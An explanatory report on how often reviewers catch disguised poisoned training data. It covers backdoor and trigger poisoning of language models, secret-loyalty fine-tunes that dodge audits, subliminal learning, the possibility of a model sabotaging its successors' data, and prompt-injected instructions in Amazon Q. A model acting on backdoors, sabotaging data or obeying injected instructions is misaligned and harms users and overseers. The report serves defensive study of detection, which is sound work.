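# How well reviewers catch training data designed to look benign

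## What does it mean to catch poisoned training data in review?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters examples, the developer trains on them without noticing, and the model then behaves in a way the developer does not want. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can be poisoned at two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of words of mostly public text. In fine-tuning, a developer adjusts that model with a far smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the desired responses.

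A fine-tuning dataset can be small enough for a person or another language model to read all of it before training starts. Few researchers have measured how often such a reader would notice poisoned examples, especially examples written to look ordinary. Software engineers, however, have reviewed one another's code for about fifty years, and some of the evidence from those reviews concerns malicious changes disguised as harmless ones.

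### Fine-tuning, and how it goes wrong

A pre-trained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly, and fine-tuning makes it usable. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning is now cheap enough for individual developers, who use it to build programming assistants, specialist advisers and autonomous agents.

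A training example can be as mundane as the prompt "How do I keep basil fresh?" paired with the response "Trim the stems and stand them in a glass of water, away from direct sun." The training software feeds in the prompt, calculates the probability the model gives each successive word of the response, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those words more probable. Over thousands of examples, these adjustments add up to a general change in behaviour that extends well beyond the topic of any one example. A typical dataset, Databricks Dolly 15k, contains about 15,000 records that employees of the software company Databricks wrote from scratch, according to AIKosh, an Indian government catalogue of datasets. Each record has an instruction, a response and sometimes a piece of context.

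Poison works through the same mechanism. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions that carried a particular phrase and got a full answer. The model learned the distinction. It went on refusing harmful questions when the phrase was absent and complied when the phrase was there. Unwanted behaviour of this conditional sort is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. A developer who tests the finished model without knowing the trigger will probably see nothing wrong, which is a good reason to look for the poison earlier, in the data. (It also took surprisingly few poisoned examples, and the number hardly grew with the size of the dataset.)

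### Who could add a poisoned example

According to Li and colleagues, most published attacks assume an attacker who can add examples to the fine-tuning data but can't change anything else. Whether anyone has that access depends on where the data comes from, which developers seldom publish. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of Olmo 3's main fine-tuning dataset. Of its 2.1 million examples, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot, and 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. So roughly one example in seven began with something written by a member of the public.

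Outsiders can also poison training data in other ways. Souly and colleagues note that companies often buy fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, though they concede that the practicality of this has not been well studied. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks, assumes that developers download unverified datasets from public repositories. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers untrusted members of a crowd who contribute directly, and reports that their poisoned contributions were hard for filters to detect.

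Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that an attacker generally needs inside access to poison the fine-tuning data of the most advanced models, because their makers draw most of it from private sources. User feedback is an exception, since some of it flows back into training. They rate nation-states as the likeliest attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. They also suspect that companies vet internal datasets less strictly than text from the open web because companies expect attacks to come from outside, which is a plausible guess. Outsiders have poisoned pre-training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 planted text in public code repositories that opened a way around the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. An attacker hardly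 needs inside access to poison the data of a small company that fine-tunes on whatever it can download.

AI systems that write training data are the newest possible source of poisoning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Olmo team replaced responses from older models with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to generate training data for later ones. In the worst case they describe, a model undermines the company's safety work and leaves the next generation less safe. They cite audits as evidence that current models are unlikely to do this. Still, a model that writes a whole file could poison any number of its examples, whereas an employee with a grudge might slip ten into a file of thousands.

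### Why code review is the natural comparison

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it goes in. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces the formal version to a 1976 paper by Michael Fagan on inspections at IBM. Everyday review is less formal. At Google, an engineer uploads a change to a review tool, which shows the difference between the old code and the new. One or more colleagues read it and leave comments. The author revises, sometimes over several rounds, until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". After any further approvals, the author may add it to the shared codebase.

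A change to a dataset can pass through almost identical steps. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* puts the number of datasets on that company's platform, the main public exchange for AI models and data, at 1.5 million, and its repositories keep a version history just as code repositories do. Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* describes how outsiders propose changes: they open a pull request, the standard name for a proposed change in software, and the owner can inspect the altered files and discuss them before accepting. The reviewer's predicament is the same too. Both kinds of reviewer see what somebody submitted and have to infer whether it will do harm, usually with other work waiting. (The likeness has limits, chiefly that some harmful data contains nothing a reader could recognise.)

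Catch rates from software are an imperfect guide, though, because code reviewers mostly do things other than look for errors. Google cares more about whether colleagues can understand a change than whether it is correct. *The End of Code Review* cites research in which most of the reviewers' comments were style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent. Review does stop many security flaws, but *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 that had escaped it in a single project, Google's Chromium OS. Those flaws were honest mistakes, and a change that its author has made look ordinary to reviewers ought to be harder to spot.

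### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned. This proportion is realistic enough, since *PoisonForge* also uses about 1%. A reviewer reads the whole dataset and flags 107 examples.

| | Poisoned | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

In a hypothetical dataset of 10 poisoned and 990 harmless examples, a reviewer flags 8 of the poisoned examples and 99 of the harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples flagged, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples flagged, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of the whole dataset that is poisoned, or 1%.

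A detection rate means little without a false positive rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training examples are poisoned. A reviewer who catches 80% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones will raise 107 flags, of which 99 are false alarms, about twelve for every real find. A second reviewer with the same detection rate and a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 10 false alarms and 8 correct flags, which would take much less work to follow up. A reviewer who flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but the flags don't help the developer tell poisoned examples from harmless ones. Banerjee and Aarne make the same complaint about automatic filters for training data, many of which detect poison well in controlled settings but throw out too much harmless material to be practical at scale.

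The share of flags that turn out to be right has its own name, precision, and it depends on prevalence as well as on the reviewer. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the prevalence, then

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the numbers in the table this gives 7.5%. Leave the reviewer alone and raise the prevalence to 12.5%, and it gives 53%.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) show the effect in real data. They fine-tuned models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician under narrow conditions, and mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. An AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated 100 random conversations from each mixture for concern on a scale from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of a mixture was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned.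 At 6.25% it was 3 of 5, and at 3.125% it was 1 of 3.

They describe this as precision degrading, which is accurate, but the reviewer may not have got any worse. The result at a 12.5% poisoned share implies that the reviewer was 17.5 times as likely to give the top rating to a poisoned conversation as to a harmless one. If that ratio stays constant as the poisoned share falls, the formula gives an expected precision of 71%, then 54%, then 36%, close to what they saw. At the 1% share used in the table, it would be about 15%. With so few flags, the agreement could be luck, but the falling share of poisoned conversations is enough to explain the drop.

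Many reviewers, especially AI reviewers, give each example a score, and someone else chooses the cut-off for flagging it. Raising the cut-off lowers both the detection rate and the false positive rate. To compare reviewers without choosing a cut-off, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

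AUROC takes no account of prevalence, so a reviewer can score well on it and still raise many false alarms for each real find. The reviewer in the table, treated as someone who scores every example either 1 or 0, has an AUROC of 0.85, which most people would call good, but raises twelve false alarms for each real find. A high AUROC from a test in which half the examples were poisoned is therefore a poor guide to the workload when only 1% of examples are poisoned.

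### Catching one, or removing them all

Precision also doesn't count the poisoned conversations that review misses. A random hundred conversations from Lamerton and Roger's 12.5% mixture should contain about twelve poisoned ones, so the five that got the top rating were probably fewer than half. Lamerton and Roger are not very concerned about this because they think a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

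A reviewer is far more likely to catch at least one poisoned example than to catch all of them. If a reviewer flags each poisoned example with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, they will catch at least one out of ten 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰), but all ten only about six times in a million. Even the 80% reviewer from the table would catch all ten only 11% of the time.

Real reviewers will do worse than 97%, because misses are unlikely to be independent. Poisoned examples from one author tend to resemble one another, so a reviewer who misses the first may well miss the other nine. Whoever follows up on the flags must also recognise the genuine one among the false alarms, which is easy with three flags and tedious with 107.

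Which of the two goals matters depends on what the developer does next. A developer who rejects a whole contribution or halts training after finding one bad example needs to catch only one, while a developer who runs an automatic filter and trains on the rest needs to remove nearly all of them. Banerjee and Aarne consider automatic filtering in pre-training. If a filter removes 99.9% of poison, the attacker must supply a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of 287,000. That is still only 0.00029% of a training corpus of 100 trillion tokens, even though they assume, in the defender's favor, that the filter has no false positives. Filtering helps the defender more in fine-tuning, because an attacker can't hide a thousandfold increase in poison in a dataset of a few thousand examples.

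### What there is to see

So far we have assumed that each poisoned example contains something a reviewer could find. This is true of only some poisoned data, and a detection rate means little unless we know which kind the reviewer was looking at.

**The harm is visible in a single example.** *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes an experiment that mixed 250 openly harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones. Fine-tuning on the mixture severely damaged the safety of three language models, while the clean data alone had little effect. Anyone who read one of the 250 could see the problem. Many backdoors, including the one Souly and colleagues built, also fit this category because the harmful answer appears in plain text beside the trigger, even if the reader doesn't know what the trigger is for. Example-by-example review, in which the reviewer judges each example alone, can work on data like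 this.

**The harm is visible only across many examples.** Suppose forty answers in a dataset of travel advice recommend the same hotel chain. Together they advertise the chain, but a reviewer who judges each answer alone will pass all forty because each looks like an ordinary recommendation. Finding the pattern takes dataset-level review, which looks at many examples together. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested malicious datasets in which every example was harmless on its own and so got through content moderation. The reviewers were auditing agents, AI reviewers that can use tools, for instance to read through the dataset and question the trained model before giving a verdict.

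**The harm is visible neither in a single example nor in the whole dataset.** In subliminal learning, a model with a strong preference for cats, for example, generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists develops the same preference. The lists contain only numbers, so a reader would find no sign of the preference in one list or in all of them.

Researchers still dispute how much weight this last case deserves. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on. The effect also generally faded when the instructions at the top of the prompt differed between training and testing, and one of the models they tried, Llama 3.1, did not show it at all. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic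 Learning*, have since reported poisoned data whose effect depends on the harmless data around it, so a contribution can pass review, and even a trial training run, on its own and still do harm as part of a larger dataset.

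## How many security flaws do human code reviewers find when nobody is hiding them?

Reviewers miss most security flaws unless the flaw is famous or someone has told them to look. The clearest numbers come from two experiments led by University of Zurich researchers, who planted security flaws in short pieces of code and counted how many developers noticed. The flaws were undisguised and of a kind that programmers often introduce by accident, so the results are a starting point for guessing how well reviewers would do against someone deliberately hiding flaws.

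### Reviewers with no hint

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Of the participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers wrote the change, about 140 lines of Java, from scratch so that nobody would already know the code. They told participants that they wanted to improve code review, but did not mention security.

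Each participant was randomly given one of two flaws, both of which arise when a program trusts whatever a user types. Eighty people got an SQL injection, in which the program pastes the user's text into a database command, so a user who types part of a command can change what the database does. This flaw is a stock textbook example and the subject of a popular web comic. The other 66 people got a program that accepted a quantity without checking its range, which let a user gain by entering a negative number. This second flaw is less well known, though the fix is much the same.

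Of the 80 reviewers, 52 found the injection (65%). Of the 66, only 14 found the unchecked quantity (21%).

General carelessness doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also put an ordinary bug, an error in an edge case, into both versions to see whether people were taking the task seriously. Of the 66 people who received the version with the unchecked quantity, 37 found the ordinary bug, more than twice as many as found the security flaw. Finding the bug was not significantly associated with finding the flaw.

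The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen more people found the injection, bringing the total to 81%, and seven more found the unchecked quantity, bringing that total to 32%. Eight of those who never found it had mistaken the edge-case bug for the vulnerability. Altogether, 60 people still failed to find the vulnerability in about 140 lines of code.

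### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Some of those 20 late finds might have come from the second reading alone, even without a warning. To avoid this problem, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, randomly divided 150 participants into four groups and gave the groups different instructions before they started. All of them reviewed the same 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website.

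The code had two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly. Two security engineers had found both flaws in a trial run, so a competent reviewer could find them.

One group received no special instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instructions plus a checklist, which was either a general one with 22 items or one with only the seven items relevant to this code. The researchers adapted both checklists from a list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security.

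| What reviewers received | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Request to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Request and 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Request and 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The percentages here and above follow from the counts. Both papers print a few that don't match their own tables.)

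A few sentences asking reviewers to focus on security raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%. Each reviewer could find two flaws. The 33 uninstructed reviewers found 8 of a possible 66, and the 41 who received only the request found 44 of a possible 82. According to the paper's abstract, the request "increases eight times the probability" of detection, but that figure is the rise in the odds, which went from 8:58 to 44:38, while the probability rose about 4.4 times.

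The detection rate roughly tripled for MD5 and rose about fifteenfold for the logged password. But the starting figure for the password is based on one person, who worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of logging.

Reviewers with a checklist found the planted flaws 55% of the time, barely more than the 54% for those given only the request. This is surprising, since the checklists contained items that pointed to those flaws. The experiment was too small to rule out a gain of about ten percentage points, but participants' accounts suggest why a checklist might not help much. Some had spotted the problem before consulting it. Others lacked the knowledge to answer its questions, including one who considered the choice of algorithm during the review and judged MD5 a good one. A few said they ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing.

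A separate team, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021), got a similar result in *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*. They had freelance developers review password-storage code and prompted half of them to think about security, which had a significant effect. The freelancers said they felt responsible for security, yet almost half wanted to release the insecure code.

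### Attention and skill

Reviewers who found the MD5 flaw because they were asked to look must have already known that MD5 is broken, or known enough to check, since a short request couldn't have taught them that. They hadn't been looking. Because Braz and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, we can roughly estimate that out of every 100 chances to catch a flaw, these reviewers would catch 12 without being asked and another 42 if asked to look. They would miss the other 46 either way, through ignorance or oversight.

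So attention was the bigger problem for the flaws in that experiment, but not for the unchecked quantity in the 2021 one. After a warning, only 7 of the 52 people who had missed the unchecked quantity found it, compared with 13 of the 28 who had missed the injection. A warning seems to work best on reviewers who already know what the attack looks like. Telling reviewers of training data to "look out for poison" may therefore help less, because few of them will have seen any.

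Developers' accounts of their own review habits are also mixed. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners, most of whom worked on software where security mattered. Nine mentioned security when asked what they focused on in review, but after the researchers raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it. The most common difficulty they reported was a lack of training and knowledge, and two-thirds said their companies provided no security training.

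Other instructions can draw reviewers' attention away from security. In *Write, Read, or Fix?* (2024), Fulton, Lewis and colleagues gave Python programmers encryption code with five planted security flaws and six ordinary bugs. Some participants only had to read the code and say what they would change. Others had to fix it and could run a set of tests, but none of the five security flaws made a test fail. Those fixing the code tended to focus on getting it to run and pass the tests, and they identified a much narrower range of vulnerabilities than the readers did.

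The Zurich experiments leave out the false positive rate. The researchers scored each review for whether it mentioned the planted flaws, so alerted reviewers might have found more of them just by reporting more problems of every kind. An older experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite for its low detection, gives some reason to worry about this. Its researchers hired 30 developers to look for security problems in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better.

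One would expect that pattern if the developers differed in how readily they flagged code as well as in how well they could tell good code from bad. Asking reviewers to look for security problems could also make them flag code more readily. If so, the jump from 12% to 54% overstates how much better they became at telling good code from bad.

### What gets past review in real projects

Volunteers who read 160 lines of a stranger's code are in a different position from engineers who review their colleagues' work every day. But nobody can calculate a detection rate for a real project, because the total number of flaws in its code is unknown. Researchers have had to rely on the comments that reviewers leave and the flaws that turn up later.

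About 1% of code review comments concern security, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research. The survey also reports that files with a history of defects often get less rigorous review than clean ones. The 1% may be an undercount, because reviewers often raise a security problem without calling it one. *Following Dragons* (2026) cites an analysis of two open-source projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP, in which reviewers discussed weak or questionable code 21 to 33 times as often as they mentioned an exploitable flaw directly. It also notes that projects sometimes accept changes while a reviewer's security concern is still open, so a flaw can count as detected and still end up in the software.

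*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* compares Chromium OS code reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. The researchers searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for comments containing any of 105 security-related words, read the likely ones by hand, and found 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect. They then traced the 239 defects that had escaped review back through the project's history to the 374 changes that introduced them, all of which reviewers had approved.

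Dividing the 516 caught defects by the combined total of 890 gives 58%, but this is not the share of security defects that reviewers catch, because the researchers assembled the two groups by separate searches. The search for caught defects could miss one if the reviewer's comment used none of the 105 words, and the search for escaped defects could not include any that nobody had yet discovered. This design, which medical researchers call case-control, can show how the two groups differ, and here they differed a great deal in the kinds of defect they contained.

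| Type of defect | Caught in review | Escaped review |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource, such as memory | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between processes that run at once | 109 | 13 |
| Failure to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control over who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 |

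Reviewers did well when a few lines of code were enough to reveal the problem, such as a call to a dangerous function. They did badly when they would have had to run the program or understand a large part of it, for instance to tell whether code elsewhere had already released memory that was still being used. The same difficulty could arise in training data when the harm is visible only across many examples.

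Projects elsewhere have similar weak spots. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) studied OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities. According to the summary in *SeRe* (2026), reviewers there often flagged badly coordinated processes and unreleased resources but often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. In contrast, 65% of the Zurich participants found a SQL injection flaw without any hint, but theirs was a textbook case with the whole vulnerable command in plain view.

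The Chromium OS researchers also built a statistical model to separate the reviews that caught a defect from those that missed one. Its AUROC was 0.91, which is high, but they measured it on the same reviews they used to build the model. The most informative of the model's nine factors was the number of directories a change touched. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when that number was higher. They did better when they had often reviewed the file before, when they and the author regularly reviewed each other's work, and when the review took longer. The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high if the change was a bug fix. The researchers think people read bug fixes with extra caution, which would fit the Zurich finding about attention.

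Unexpectedly, reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch a security defect. Perhaps they were tired or rushed, or perhaps spotting security flaws is a separate skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't build. They may also have been given harder changes to review. The data don't show which explanation is right, but there was also no sign among the 30 hired developers that experience guarantees better results.

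Having more reviewers didn't clearly help. In Chromium OS, the number of people on a review made no significant difference after controlling for other factors. *SeRe* describes similar findings from 3,126 open-source projects, where thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities but the number of reviewers had little effect. Braz and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this question disagree. If the null result is right, a second reviewer may often miss the same things as the first, or each may rely on the other to look carefully.

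Nobody appears to have directly repeated the Zurich experiments or the Chromium OS comparison in 2025 or 2026. The Zurich figures therefore describe developers from before AI coding assistants became common, and reviewers who now read machine-written code every day may have developed different habits.

### Whether these rates are a ceiling for disguised flaws

A disguised flaw is probably harder to spot than one nobody tried to hide, if the reviewer, the kind of flaw and the instructions are the same. But treating the detection rates from the experiments as an upper limit for a real team is riskier, because some differences between real conditions and the experiments raise the rate and others lower it.

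Several things probably made detection rates in the experiments higher than they would be in ordinary code review. The participants knew that researchers would examine their reviews. They had only one short change to read, everything they needed was on the page, and no other work was waiting. The researchers also chose well-documented types of flaw and excluded people who didn't finish or showed little sign of effort. In the 2022 experiment, 522 people opened the link, 165 completed every step, and 150 were included in the results. Those who remained were presumably more conscientious than average.

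Other conditions probably made the rates too low. None of the participants knew the codebase, and the Chromium OS results suggest that familiarity with a file helps. They also had little to lose, and Braz and colleagues concede that developers may pay closer attention to their own projects, where the stakes are higher. Each participant also worked alone, while a real change may face automated checks and several reviewers. Two reviewers who each caught 54% of flaws independently would together catch 79%, although the evidence on the number of reviewers suggests that the true gain is smaller.

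Detection rates also vary with what reviewers are told. A warning raised detection of the SQL injection from 65% to 81%, and a request raised detection of the logged password from 3% to 46%. A team that expects sabotage could well catch more disguised flaws than an unsuspecting team catches accidental ones. Deliberate flaws may also come with clues that accidental ones lack, such as a change with no obvious purpose, which a reviewer might question without spotting the flaw itself.

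The Zurich figures are best read as an upper limit on how often one reviewer finds a common type of flaw in a short, unfamiliar change. If somebody has disguised the flaw, finding it about half the time would be a good result for a reviewer who is looking for security problems, and about one time in eight would be good for a reviewer who isn't.

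## What happened when someone disguised a malicious code change?

In most of the known cases, the attacker never had to get past a reviewer. Some attackers broke into an account or a server, and others persuaded an overworked developer to give them control of the project. So we can learn little from these cases about how often reviewers catch a disguised change. The closest thing to a test is a 2020 experiment on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, rejected all three flawed changes, but according to the researchers, the maintainers noticed the planted flaw in only one.

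### Attackers who went around the reviewers

In 2003 the Linux kernel's developers kept their master copy in a system called BitKeeper and a duplicate in another system for people who disliked BitKeeper. On 5 November Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, found a change in the duplicate that nobody had approved. Someone had broken into the server and added a backdoor, a hidden way past a system's protections. Its two lines of code could give a program complete control of the machine. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), an expert who read the lines casually would have taken them for harmless error checking.

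An automatic job caught the change, rather than someone reading the code. McVoy (2003) explained on the kernel's mailing list that the job compared the two copies every night and sent an email if they differed. He repaired the duplicate in less than 24 hours. He first reported the change as a procedural nuisance, but after he posted the two suspicious lines, other programmers easily worked out what they did.

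In March 2021, someone added malicious code directly to the main repository of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The change carried the name of PHP's creator, Rasmus Lerdorf, and was labelled as a typo correction. PHP's developers also read changes after they are added, and they noticed this one within hours. They removed it, the attacker restored it under the name of another developer, Nikita Popov, and they removed it again before it reached any release. Among the known attacks, this is the clearest case of developers catching malicious code by reading it, but the disguise was weak, and Popov told the news site BleepingComputer that the code was rather obviously malicious.

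The malicious change in the Amazon Q incident of July 2025 was even less disguised. An intruder used a badly configured access token to add an instruction to a code editor extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. The instruction told the assistant, in plain English, to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered extension, which had nearly a million installations, on 17 July and acted about six days later, after reports from outside. The company said a syntax error had stopped the code from running. Anyone who read the instruction would have understood it, so presumably nobody at Amazon read it before the release.

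Other recent attackers used stolen credentials, and their changes came to light in a variety of ways:

- In March 2025, a security company's monitoring tool picked up an unexpected network connection from tj-actions/changed-files, a component that about 23,000 code repositories used.
- In September 2025, an automated scanner flagged new versions of chalk, debug and other popular JavaScript packages after their maintainer fell for a phishing email.
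- In March 2026, a malicious release of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to language models, crashed a developer's computer because the attacker had made a programming mistake.

### Attackers who took over the project

In 2018 event-stream, a small JavaScript package that other programs build on, had over 1.5 million downloads a week, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had moved on to other things and gave control to a stranger who offered to help. On 9 September the new maintainer released a version that depended on another package, flatmap-stream. A later version of flatmap-stream contained code for stealing cryptocurrency.

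The new maintainer didn't need anyone's approval, but a reviewer might not have caught the attack anyway. The harmful version of flatmap-stream wasn't released until early October, so someone who inspected the September change would have found nothing malicious. *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), by npm, the company that runs the main registry of JavaScript packages, adds that the code did nothing except on the systems of one target, a wallet app called Copay. The malicious code reached several released versions of the app.

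The attacker's code also used an outdated encryption function, which produced a warning on other people's screens. According to Wayne's *Stamping on Event-Stream*, the attack was discovered only because someone noticed the warning. The timeline in Snyk's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) shows that a user first suspected an attack on 20 November and that npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November. By then the harmful version had been available for about seven weeks.

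A much more patient attacker put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. From late 2021, an account called Jia Tan sent useful patches to the project's only maintainer, Lasse Collin. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and needed help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases, and the 24 February 2024 release contained the backdoor, which could let the attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Someone reading the public source code would have had little chance of finding it, because the harmful code there was not readable and part of it appeared only in the packaged release.

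Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, exposed the backdoor on 29 March. He had noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ. The backdoor had lasted 34 days and reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

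An independent reviewer did look at one of Jia Tan's earlier changes. In November 2021, the account proposed a small improvement to libarchive, a separate project. The change also removed a safety precaution. A maintainer accepted it, and it stayed in place for more than two years, until developers rechecked the account's work after Freund's announcement. It is still unclear whether Jia Tan meant the change as sabotage.

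The table separates cases that someone exposed by reading the change from those discovered in another way. It includes the Minnesota experiment, described below.

| Case | What reviewers saw beforehand | Who let it in | How long it lasted | Exposed by reading the change | Exposed by other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel duplicate, 2003 | Nothing | Intruder | Less than a day after discovery | No | Automatic comparison of two copies |
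| event-stream, 2018 | No independent review | Attacker, as maintainer | About 7 weeks | No | Warning about an outdated function |
| Minnesota's three flawed patches, 2020 | Small bug fixes from strangers | Nobody | Never went in | One planted flaw; other faults in two patches | Researchers revealed the deception |
| PHP, 2021 | Nothing | Intruder | Hours | Yes, after it went in | No |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | No independent review | Attacker, as maintainer | 34 days | No | Slow logins |
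| tj-actions, 2025 | Nothing | Intruder | About a day | No | Unexpected network connection |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Apparently nothing | Intruder | About 6 days after release | Unclear | Outside reports |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | Nothing | Intruder | Hours | No | Automated scanner |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Nothing | Intruder | Hours | No | Crash |

In most of these cases nobody had a chance to read the change before it went in, so they don't show that reading fails eight times out of nine. Once something else had made people suspicious, they generally found the harmful code by reading.

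### The Minnesota experiment

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether a stranger could get a vulnerability into open-source software by hiding it in a small, apparently useful bug fix. They called such changes "hypocrite commits". In August 2020 they emailed patches (proposed code changes) to the Linux kernel's maintainers under two invented names and told nobody that it was an experiment.

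The two accounts sent five patches. The table combines the researchers' description in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021) with the findings of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers. Lu (2021) quoted the board's report in a reply to the kernel mailing list.

| Patch | What it was | What the maintainers did | Did they notice the planted flaw? |
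|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meant to be flawed, but actually valid | Accepted it after a week | There was none |
| 2 | Flawed | Rejected it in about seven hours | Yes |
| 3 | Flawed | Pointed out other faults within five hours | No, according to the researchers |
| 4 | Flawed | Pointed out another fault after six days | No, according to the researchers |
| 5 | An attempt at a genuine fix, sent from the wrong account | Ignored it | There was none |

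Patch 1 was valid because the researchers had misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked. The maintainers had an advantage with patch 2 because someone else had submitted an almost identical patch in 2019, which kernel maintainers had accepted and later withdrawn because it introduced a flaw. One maintainer remembered this, and another had given a talk about it.

The board concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that the review process had worked as intended. The researchers agreed that none of the three flawed patches got in, but said the maintainers had missed the planted flaw in two of them. LWN, a news site that covers the kernel, also noted that maintainers sometimes rejected the patches for reasons other than the planted bugs (quoted by Slashdot user destinyland, in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*).

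These accounts are compatible, because the maintainers kept out 100% of the flawed patches and identified 33% of the planted flaws. The rejection rate matters most to people who use Linux today, but the identification rate matters more against a persistent attacker, who could fix the faults a reviewer pointed out and try again. In patch 3, the reviewer found a fault of the same general kind as the planted one and suggested reorganising the code around it. The researchers never sent a revised version, so nobody knows whether the planted flaw would have survived.

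The researchers' earlier account is harder to reconcile with the emails. In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) said they sent three incorrect patches. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would immediately reveal the flaw and supply a correct version. They wrote that the maintainers confirmed in all three cases that they would drop the incorrect patch. But the record published four months later shows that the maintainers themselves objected to the flawed patches and approved only the valid one.

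Accounts differ on the number of patches. The paper presented three, of which patch 1 was valid and patches 2 and 3 were flawed. It left out patch 4, which the researchers considered too similar to the others. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of them valid, excluding one sent by accident. The board said it could not see why the paper had called patch 1 incorrect, and the researchers conceded that the paper should have explained this.

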